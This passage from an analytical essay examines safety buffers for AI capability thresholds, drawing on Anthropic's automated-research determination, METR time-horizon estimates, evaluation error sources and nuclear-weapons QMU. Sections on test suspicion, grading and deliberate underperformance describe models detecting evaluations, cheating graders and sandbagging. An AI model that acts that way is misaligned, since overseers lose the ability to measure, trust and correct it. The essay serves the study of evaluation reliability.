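| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | yes, as a safety margin | none fixed, but it must suit the risk | later improvements, faulty assessments, failing safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | yes, below each critical level | no fixed size | progress between rounds of tests |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | only an indicator that prompts closer study | test results, with no stated distance | automated tests cannot settle the question alone |
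| Anthropic, September 2023 | yes | sixfold effective compute | progress between tests and during them |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | no separate buffer | none | expected progress can count towards one threshold |

### A threshold that Anthropic met on expectation

The last entry refers to Anthropic's threshold for automated research, the only one in its policy with a number attached. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. A "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress also meets the threshold. Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, compared with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. It must also be plausible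 that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The words "or expect" matter because measurements of progress come late. A benchmark trend speeds up only after faster research has produced better models, so by the time the trend is clear, the research has been going faster for months. The newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares how Anthropic described this problem in successive versions of its share prospectus. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened.

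In the amendment of 10 November, Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold. It based this on the abilities it expected future models to have and on its "overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. One day earlier, the company had written that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerned a single model and the later one concerned the direction of the company's research.

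By then the measurements were close to the threshold. In August, Anthropic had reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, saw the unredacted report and, according to Zinner, calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed what it calls an early warning threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

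The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5 per cent, far too small to detect with evidence of this quality. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of what its evaluators saw had several plausible interpretations. A warning level of, say, 1.5 would have been reached in the summer, and nobody would have needed to argue over the second decimal place. Without one, Anthropic had only its expectations as a reason to act before the measurements settled the matter. METR published its overall finding five days before the determination, and AP (2026) reported it as development around twice as fast as a year earlier.

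METR's phrase "early warning threshold" suggests a second reserve. A model that has crossed the threshold may still be some distance from causing serious harm, just as a structure can exceed its design load without falling down. A developer could therefore argue that a threshold set low enough needs no buffer. That argument works only if everyone treats the threshold as low. If the company waits for proof of a crossing before it starts preparing safeguards, the delay uses up the second reserve.

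Acting on expectation serves as a buffer, but one with no stated length. The filing does not identify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. Zinner notes that METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not discuss after Anthropic's redactions, which the company said protected information that could help other developers. Outsiders could, at least in principle, check the sixfold buffer promised in 2023 against test results. Here they can see that the trigger came before the measurement, but not whether it came a month or a year before.

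The consequences of meeting the threshold have also changed since 2023. Under the current policy, Anthropic plans ambitious research on security, comprehensive logs of critical AI development work, which AI systems will help search for threats, and systematic tests of how its models behave. If it publishes a heavily redacted risk report on models beyond the threshold, it must show every section of the fuller private version to at least one outside reviewer, though it may divide the sections among several reviewers. Anthropic commits to delaying development only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or if all competitors that have or will soon have one have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. In the November filing, the company wrote that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

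## How wrong AI evaluations can be

Evaluators can't measure an AI system as precisely as a laboratory measures a steel bar. Their errors are often far larger than the 1.5 per cent difference between 1.97 and 2, so the two are hard to tell apart. Evaluators may fail to bring out what a model can do, choose tasks that don't resemble the work that matters, run out of hard tasks, or grade the results wrongly. The model may behave differently because it detects signs that it is being tested, and a much better successor may exist by the time anyone acts on the result.

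The direction of an error matters as much as its size. If an evaluation makes a model look weaker than it is, the developer may release it without the safeguards it needs. A safety buffer is meant to prevent this. If the evaluation makes the model look stronger than it is, the developer installs safeguards too early, which wastes effort, and a buffer increases that waste.

### Ability measured in human hours

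*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) proposed the time horizon as a way to express AI ability in human terms. METR timed people with relevant expertise on software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may need much less than 12 hours to complete them.

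METR's method assumes that tasks get harder for AI in step with the logarithm of the time people need. One way to write this is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>s</sup>),

where P is the model's chance of success, t the human time for the task, h the horizon and s a number for how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 12 hours and s at 1, a value chosen for illustration, the model has an 80 per cent chance on a 3-hour task and a 20 per cent chance on a 48-hour one.

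Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption and recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take humans about 30 minutes turned out to be hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This affects the early history of the trend more than today's models, whose horizons are far longer than 30 minutes.

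*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's time horizon estimates for two Anthropic models released two and a half months apart. The estimate was about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the later model. In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the horizon of the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week, doubling every 3.6 months.

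METR's older estimate was that the time horizon doubles every 7 months, which makes it about 3.3 times as long after a year. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it becomes about ten times as long in a year.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation errors are the hardest to estimate, because nobody knows what a model would have scored with perfect prompting and tools. In one such error, Anthropic's testers did not always give a model several attempts at a task.

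The formula suggests that this effect could be large. Suppose a user gives the model with the 12-hour horizon three tries at each task and can tell which try worked. If the tries are independent, the model needs only a 21 per cent chance on each to succeed half the time, and the formula gives it that chance on tasks of about 46 hours. A tester who allows one try would then understate the horizon almost fourfold. Real attempts are not independent, since a model often fails twice for the same reason, so the true horizon with three tries is shorter than 46 hours. Testers can find it only by running the extra attempts.

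Outside testers also have less computing power than developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's estimate that AI companies run their own models with 10,000 times more compute than the public can. The estimate is rough, but testing with less compute can only make a model look weaker than it is when its developer runs it.

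### Tasks that differ from the real work

The largest gap on record is in the other direction. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google published on AI's performance in their own staff's work. He found that, at an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

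The ratios are probably too high as a measure of the tasks alone. Naam's benchmark horizons are converted from an index of other test scores, so any error in the conversion would carry over to the ratios. Each company also decides what counts as a task and as a success.

METR's own update supports him on the direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, describes two of the new tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers have improved their models most in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reward success during training. Rewarding a good choice of research direction is much harder,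 because it may take months to see whether the choice was good.

### Tests that run out of hard tasks

If a laboratory's machine can pull with at most 100 kilonewtons and a bar doesn't break, the laboratory learns only that the bar can hold at least 100 kilonewtons. AI testers have the same problem when a model solves nearly every task in a test, and they call such a test saturated.

Opus 4.6's interval was so wide because the model had nearly saturated METR's suite. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that the suite had few very long tasks and that researchers had often guessed how long people would take on those. The interval is also lopsided, running from less than half the central estimate to 5.5 times it. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the model could have been anywhere from about four months behind its estimate to nine months ahead.

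In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to set a quick upper bound on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR could not establish the bound. METR still concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on the trend in earlier models and on a small amount of information from Anthropic. The trend is a reliable substitute for a hard test only if progress continues to follow it.

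According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's commentary, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated by August. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence.

### Mistakes in grading

An evaluator can also run a good test and get the result wrong. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, citing a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". One answer can matter in a small survey, and this error made the model look less capable. METR objected more strongly to the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone,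 but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests.

Cheating has the opposite effect, since a model that tricks the grader gets credit for work it didn't do. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how evaluators found many cases of cheating by having an AI system read the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. If the evaluators had graded only the final output, some of those cases would presumably have counted as successes.

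Errors in the human times distort every model's horizon at once. METR took the average time of the people who succeeded at a task and treated it as exact. In ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong recalculated the horizons with that uncertainty included:

- Counting the time of people who tried and failed raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.
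- If the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical, by about as much as individuals normally differ, the horizons shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
- The doubling time moves by less than 10 per cent in every version.

The doubling time holds steady because an error that affects all models equally cancels out of the trend. The error would not cancel if METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more of METR's data. So METR's chart is much better evidence of how fast models improve than of how far any one model is from a fixed threshold.

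### Models that suspect a test

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96 per cent of cases, that it might be in such an evaluation.

This figure measures only suspicion, and a model could suspect a test and still behave exactly as it would elsewhere. To find the error, testers have to compare the model's behaviour with and without suspicion, but at a rate of 96 per cent they have few cases without it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of cases when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test. Only 40 of 1,000 test cases would be free of suspicion, and about two times out of three the testers would see no misbehaviour. The average rate of misbehaviour in the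 test would be 0.04 per cent, a twenty-fifth of the rate in real use if the model suspects nothing there.

The error could also affect tests of ability if a model deliberately did badly to avoid triggering safeguards. METR looked for this in GPT-5 and judged it unlikely, based partly on the model's reasoning and partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the measurements could be misleading. Checking a model's written reasoning works only while that reasoning is a reasonably accurate account of why the model acts, and METR expected that extending its approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

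### Growth between tests, and forecasts of growth

Even an accurate evaluation goes out of date as models improve. In October 2024, Anthropic allowed up to six months of accumulated improvements between comprehensive assessments. In six months, a model's time horizon grows by a factor of 1.8 at METR's older doubling time of 7 months, and by a factor of 3.2 at the more recent doubling time of 3.6 months.

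Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress, which makes it harder for developers to allow for it. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters, people with a strong record on other questions, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, and only company leaders expected slightly too much. Todd had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 per cent by September.

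Cotra made a similar error with time horizons. In January 2026, she guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. By early March, she thought these forecasts were much too conservative. In November, the newest models had horizons of about a working week, near the top of her range, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

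The post *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR revised its suite in early 2026, estimated growth at about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once developers were already spending a sizeable part of their compute on reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts). The November doubling time still implied growth of about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not yet begun. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested several growth curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability.

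### An outside reader at Anthropic

The clearest recent case of an evaluator error that someone else found concerns how much Anthropic's own research had sped up. In its August 2026 risk report, the company put the acceleration below the factor of 2 set in its threshold for automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the report, which METR was able to read and in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said that an overall acceleration above 2 seemed plausible.

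According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", since one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate, but the error was leaving out the uncertainty at the threshold, where it mattered. Only someone with the private version could have noticed. METR's comments appeared twelve weeks after the report, and a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months becomes about 1.7 times as long in that time.

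METR also made its own estimate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A team equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks examining internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

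The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives the results:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Index scores, central estimate | 1.9 |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
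| METR's overall judgment | about 2 |

METR's figure could be wrong in either direction. When the team included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR also warned that overfitting, meaning improvement on the benchmarks that doesn't carry over to other work, could have raised the estimate.

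People who saw only public models were more likely to err in the other direction. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could suggest one jump and otherwise steady progress, but the unreleased models contradict that account. He reports that estimates of the speed-up rose from at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 later and 1.9 in METR's assessment. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

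METR thinks AI may account for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but calls this very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree among themselves. In informal polls some of them put the figure as high as 12, and METR gave these answers little weight. Part of the difference is that the polls asked about a different quantity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how a doubling of overall progress could require a tenfold speed-up of researchers:

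1. A model's capabilities depend on training compute as well as on better methods, so the methods have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. If researchers' work and the compute for their experiments matter equally, the work has to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Good ideas get harder to find, and faster research uses up the easy ones sooner, which could raise the figure to about 10.

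Cotra did not work on the assessment or see the private version, and small changes to her assumptions would change the result a lot. On 6 November, she judged from public evidence that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Four days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on expected progress.

Outside readers cannot fully check METR's conclusion. METR writes that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. METR says it was free to share those conclusions, and its agreement with Anthropic also let it disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. The public can therefore see that an independent team read the evidence and would have summarised it differently, but has to take the team's reading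 on trust. By contrast, an engineer who reviews a colleague's calculation can normally show where the mistake is.

### Which way the errors point

The next table roughly compares the sizes of the errors by converting each into months of progress, assuming time horizons double every 3.6 months.

| Source of error | Factor | Months of progress | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try instead of three, in the worked example | up to 3.8 | up to 7 | too low |
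| Human failures left out of the task times | 1.3 to 1.5 | 1 to 2 | too low |
| Unusually fast or slow people in the timing | 2.3 | 4 | either way |
| Nearly saturated test, Opus 4.6 | 5.5 above, 2.3 below | 9 above, 4 below | more room for too low |
| Six months since the last test | 3.2 | 6 | too low |
| Benchmark tasks tidier than real work | 33 to 41 | 18 to 19 | too high |

Most of the sources of error make models look weaker than they are, but the largest error makes them look stronger. Counting rows therefore isn't enough to tell whether evaluations overstate or understate models' abilities overall. Adding up the months isn't either, because several of these errors can overlap in one evaluation.

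A better reason to expect underestimates is that failure is weaker evidence than success. A model that solves a task without cheating has shown that it can, but a model that fails may only have been prompted badly or given too few attempts. People are also more likely to discover underestimates. If a later user gets a model to do something its testers thought impossible, the underestimate becomes obvious. An overestimate usually leads to some extra safeguards and no incident, so people have little reason to look for it.

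The direction of the error also depends on which capability the threshold covers. Someone trying to make a weapon with a model's help can try many times and needs to succeed only once, so a test of what the model can do half the time may understate the danger. A company that wants to replace its researchers needs reliable work on messy problems, so a good benchmark score can easily overstate how well the model would do the job. Naam's gap is therefore a stronger reason for doubt about automated research than about help with weapons.

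## Whether the engineering reasoning carries over to AI

Structural engineers turn the scatter of a load or a strength into a partial factor. A developer that knew roughly how wrong its tests were and how fast its models improved could size a safety buffer in much the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that it sets a capability threshold at a time horizon of 40 hours, about a working week. It tests its models every three months, their ability doubles every four months, and a model may be up to 1.5 times as capable as its test result. The warning level has to be low enough that a model just below it cannot cross the threshold before the next test:

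buffer = e × 2<sup>t/d</sup> = 1.5 × 2<sup>3/4</sup> ≈ 2.5,

where e is the possible underestimate, t the time between tests and d the doubling time. The developer should therefore act at about 40 per cent of the threshold, or 16 hours. A model that scores 16 hours might really have a horizon of 24, and three months later it would reach about 40.

A low warning level can also be easier to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. A developer using that suite could have told whether a model had reached 16 hours, but not whether it had reached 40.

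### How the buffer changes with its inputs

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Buffer | Act at | For a 40-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 40% | 16 hours |
| The test is exact | 1.7 | 59% | 24 hours |
| True ability up to 2.3 times the result | 3.9 | 26% | 10 hours |
| True ability up to 4.4 times the result | 7.4 | 14% | 5 hours |
| Ability doubles every 7 months | 2.0 | 50% | 20 hours |
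| Ability doubles every 2 months | 4.2 | 24% | 9 hours |
| Tests every month | 1.8 | 56% | 22 hours |
| Tests every 6 months | 4.2 | 24% | 9 hours |
| Safeguards take 2 months to install | 3.6 | 28% | 11 hours |

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, on METR's current fit, time horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. The buffer stays between 2.2 and 2.8 across that interval. Test error affects the buffer more. METR (2026) reported that the upper end of its interval for Claude Opus 4.5 had been 4.4 times the central estimate, and that a larger task suite reduced this to 2.3 times. With the other inputs unchanged, the larger suite cuts the buffer from 7.4 to 3.9, whereas testing continuously with the old suite would have cut it only to 4.4.

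Even the better interval may be too narrow, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the other 26.

The developer also has to decide how unlikely an underestimate must be to ignore. Suppose that one evaluation in 20 underestimates a model by more than a factor of 1.5, and that the logarithms of the errors follow a bell curve. Then one in 1,000 will underestimate it by more than a factor of 2.1, which raises the buffer to 3.6. To match the Eurocode's probability of 7 in 100,000, the buffer would have to be 4.3. These figures depend on the far end of the bell curve, where nobody has data on evaluations. Hansson warned of the same problem with the extremes of load and strength.

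### When ability has no ratio scale

A hanger that can carry 100 kilonewtons is twice as strong as one that can carry 50, whatever the unit. In the statistical model that Nguyen and Fithian used to recalculate METR's time horizons, ratios of AI ability depend on the scale, which is arbitrary. Anyone can shift or stretch it without changing the model's predictions. The same is true of everyday temperature scales, where 20 degrees Celsius looks like twice 10, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

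So "40 per cent of the threshold" depends on the scale used to measure capability. Under the success formula used earlier for a model with a 12-hour horizon, with the same slope, a model with a 40-hour horizon succeeds on half of its attempts at 40-hour tasks, and a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds on 29 per cent. The 16-hour model has reached 40 per cent of the threshold in hours but 57 per cent of it in success rate. If the developer applied the 40 per cent rule to success rates instead, it would act at a horizon of 10 hours, nearly three months earlier.

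Hours have a natural zero, but they measure the time people need, and the same ratio of hours can represent very different amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely changed across tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, so a warning at 12 minutes and a threshold at 30 would have given a nominal buffer of 2.5 with almost no difference in difficulty. Difficulty could also be flat among tasks of several hundred hours, where there is little data so far.

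One remedy is to state the buffer in months. The example's buffer of 2.5 equals 5.3 months of progress, which does not depend on the scale used to measure ability. But the developer then needs to forecast when the model will reach the threshold. Instead, the developer could choose a warning task that earlier models learned long before a harder one, and check how long the next models took to go from the first task to the second.

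Anthropic's threshold for automated research avoids part of the problem because it concerns a rate. If one room warms twice as fast as another in Celsius, it also does so in Fahrenheit. Similarly, shifting or stretching an index of ability doesn't change the ratio between two rates of improvement, although a nonlinear change to the scale would. A warning level at a factor of 1.5, below the threshold's factor of 2, would therefore have had a fairly clear meaning.

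### A threshold without a track record

Committees chose targets for structures by calibrating them to old designs that had stood. AI developers have no comparable stock of dangerous models that turned out to be safe. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that there is little data from past incidents, so risk estimates come mostly from modelling and expert judgment, which are less reliable.

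Developers could borrow a risk target from another industry, as many regulators have done, but these targets vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. A developer could therefore justify very different buffers depending on which industry it copied.

The best reply is that a buffer against evaluator error needs a record of errors, not of catastrophes. Every released model adds to that record as users discover abilities its testers missed. If 3 of 30 past evaluations underestimated a model's abilities by more than a factor of 1.5, a safety factor of 1.5 is too small to keep the chance of such an error to one in 20. Koessler and colleagues also suggest collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm. The toxicologists of 1954 proposed dividing by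 100 without first calibrating that figure to a target.

This reply works better for help with cyberattacks, where users try many things and talk about them, than for help with weapons, where people who succeed would keep quiet. It also assumes that errors on past models are a guide to errors on the next one.

### A quantity that keeps rising

The load on a walkway stays fairly stable, so a margin that covers a faulty hanger today will probably still cover it next year. AI capabilities can double in four months. A model may be safely below a threshold in January and its successor above it in June, so any fixed buffer will eventually be too small.

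Aircraft engineers schedule inspections according to how fast an assumed crack would grow. The buffer formula uses the growth of an AI model's ability in the same way, so growth alone is not a reason to abandon safety margins.

The comparison breaks down because engineers know how fast cracks grow better than developers know how fast AI capabilities grow. Laboratories can measure crack growth in a given alloy, and the growth of earlier cracks doesn't change how the alloy behaves. AI models, however, now do part of the research that improves AI models. Cotra thinks it is reasonable to expect by default that better models will speed up researchers more and more. If the doubling time falls from four months to two just after a test, a model that had used up the allowance for error would cross the threshold six weeks later, halfway to the next test. A developer can respond by testing after a set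 amount of progress instead of a set number of months, as Anthropic's first policy did with effective compute.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes buffers that adjust as the field advances, on the model of the rules that protect a banking system as a whole. The requirement depends partly on a measure called effective compute-at-risk:

ECAR = C × A × R,

where C is the model's effective training compute, A is its autonomy and R is its reach into other systems. A and R run from 0 to 1, relative to the frontier of the industry. A coordinator recalculates the measure whenever a model's reach changes, because a model can quickly become part of many other systems.

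Measuring against the frontier keeps the scale up to date, but it can lower a model's score when the model is no less dangerous. Suppose that a model has an A of 0.8, and a competitor then releases a system twice as autonomous as the previous leader. The first model's A falls to 0.4 and its ECAR halves, although it can do as much damage as before. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), who proposed the threshold at half of expert level, describe a similar practice as a slippery slope: comparing each new release only with existing models, which would let the total risk grow step by step. A buffer against harm should therefore be measured from a fixed threshold, even if people revise the buffer's size as progress speeds up.

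### A subject that may react to the test

A steel bar breaks at the same load whether or not it is being tested, but an AI model may detect a test and do badly on purpose. A safety factor offers little protection against this. A factor of 1.5 or 2.3 can cover most ordinary errors because they have a typical size, but deliberate underperformance does not. A model with a time horizon of 100 hours could produce a result of 10 hours, or of 1 hour.

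The most promising reply is to set an early threshold for deception itself. To deceive testers, a model has to recognise a test, understand what the result will lead to and fail convincingly. If testers find that a model falls short of one of these abilities by some margin, they have a reason to trust its other results. Raman and colleagues treat deception during evaluations as a separate risk with its own case study.

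Developers may already have lost part of that margin, since recent models often suspect they are being tested. Developers can still fine-tune a model on the task, which makes it harder for the model to keep failing on purpose, and compare its results with those of earlier models. A sudden drop in one dangerous skill while related skills improve would need an explanation.

### One method behind many results

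A crew that fits the wrong rod endangers one walkway, but a mistake in an evaluation method affects every model the laboratory assesses. In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its statistical fit, and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12, according to Metavert. That error had made models look stronger than they were, but a future one might make them look weaker.

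Suppose a laboratory assesses ten models, each with a 1 per cent chance of crossing a threshold unnoticed. On average the laboratory misses 0.1 models, whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, it will almost never miss more than one or two. If they all come from one flawed method, there is a 1 per cent chance that it misses all ten, and nobody will have a correct result for comparison.

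Shared errors also occur in structural engineering, more often than the contrast suggests. Engineers built about 60 bridges like the Dee Bridge when nobody understood how the girders could buckle. The engineers of Sleipner A relied on software results that drew their attention away from the wall that failed. A buffer covers shared errors as well as individual ones, as long as they fit within it. The correction for Opus 4.6 was a factor of 1.2, so a buffer that allowed for a factor of 1.5 would have covered it in either direction. For larger shared errors, developers need a second method that doesn't depend on the first, just as engineers returned to hand calculation for the replacement of Sleipner A.

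### A buffer in the wrong dimension

Telford gave the Menai Bridge's chains five times the iron they needed, but the wind still damaged the bridge. A buffer on one ability test is similarly useless against a route to harm that the test doesn't measure. METR expects a model's time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A buffer of 2.5 on software tasks therefore provides almost no information about a field where the model's horizon is a hundred times as long.

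An average can also hide a dangerous ability within a single field. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the task an attacker needs is in the easy third, a model can do it reliably long before its average reaches the threshold.

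*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends first working out who might cause damage and how, then identifying the abilities they lack, and then setting a threshold for each ability. In its running example, the attackers are software developers employed at a power plant or similar site. They can already program, so testers should look at whether a model helps them move through the site's network undetected.

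This gives each known route its own buffer, but it can't protect against a route that nobody has thought of. Koessler and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to list every route for a general-purpose technology. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that some systems may be dangerous in one area despite poor scores on general benchmarks, for example because of the data they were trained on, so a developer can't assume that general ability will rise before any dangerous speciality does.

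### Margins and uncertainties in nuclear weapons

The US nuclear weapons laboratories have to judge the reliability of weapons they may not test at full scale. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. In 2001, the laboratories began developing a common method for certifying the weapons without it, according to GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. The method, called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU), became the government's main method for this certification.

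The laboratories identify the quantities on which a weapon depends, such as the energy its first stage must release to set off the second. For each quantity, they estimate a margin and an uncertainty separately. The margin, M, is the distance between the expected value and the value at which the weapon fails. The uncertainty, U, is how far the expected value or the failure point might be from the truth. They then calculate the ratio M/U. At a ratio of 1, an error as large as U would eliminate the margin. Published figures for an acceptable ratio in nuclear weapons decisions range from 2 to 10.

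The 40-hour example can be written in this form by counting in doublings and taking M as the margin that will remain at the next test, which allows for growth. A model at 16 hours is 1.32 doublings below the threshold, and three months of growth will use 0.75, so M is 0.57. An underestimate by a factor of 1.5 is 0.58 doublings, so U is 0.58 and the ratio M/U is about 1. The buffer of 2.5 is therefore the smallest that QMU could accept. A ratio of 2 requires a buffer of 3.8, so the developer would act at 26 per cent of the threshold. A ratio of 10 requires a buffer of 97, so the developer would act at 25 minutes, which makes the upper end of the nuclear range a poor guide for AI.

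The main attraction of QMU is that a poor test lowers the ratio of margin to uncertainty. Suppose that two models both score 16 hours, one on a suite with many long tasks and the other on a nearly saturated suite. The second model's true horizon could be 5.5 times as long, as with Opus 4.6. A fixed buffer treats the two models alike. In QMU the first has a ratio of about 1 and the second a ratio of 0.23, so the second model's developer has to find better tasks or act as if the model had crossed the threshold.

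QMU was hard to put into practice. Congress had concerns about its use and asked the National Research Council to review it. The council found it "a sound and valuable framework" for assessing confidence in the stockpile. But a senior manager at Sandia, one of the three laboratories, told the reviewers that quantifying uncertainty was still a goal and not a reality. The council also found that QMU was helping Sandia move away from simple pass-or-fail judgments. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, had reviewed the method from 2004. *Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Pilch, Trucano and Helton, 2006) concentrates on the information that comes from computer simulation, which has to replace the missing tests.

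AI evaluators are better off than the weapons laboratories in one respect, because they can run the model itself as often as they like, though they can't observe a real attacker using it. They are worse off in most others. The laboratories have results from decades of earlier explosions, and their weapons age slowly and don't react to inspection.

QMU can also include human error if analysts count how often past tests fell outside the predicted range for unforeseen reasons and widen U accordingly. A developer would need the same kind of record, of evaluator errors, to calibrate a buffer. Such a count leaves out surprises that haven't happened yet, but decision-makers who see a precise ratio may believe that someone has accounted for them.

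### The case against buffers

The most obvious drawback of a safety margin is false alarms. Gekker and colleagues recommend testing both at a threshold and within a margin of it, but they warn that an evaluation that is too strict can needlessly limit a model's development or use, and that people may lose trust in evaluations by the time a real danger emerges. NASA officials similarly became used to O-ring erosion because each warning was followed by a safe flight.

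With the illustrative buffer, a developer whose test was accurate would act 5.3 months before it had to. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so at that pace the precaution would restrict two generations of models for no benefit. If benchmarks overstate what models can do in real work as much as Naam believes, the developer would act more than a year too early even without a buffer.

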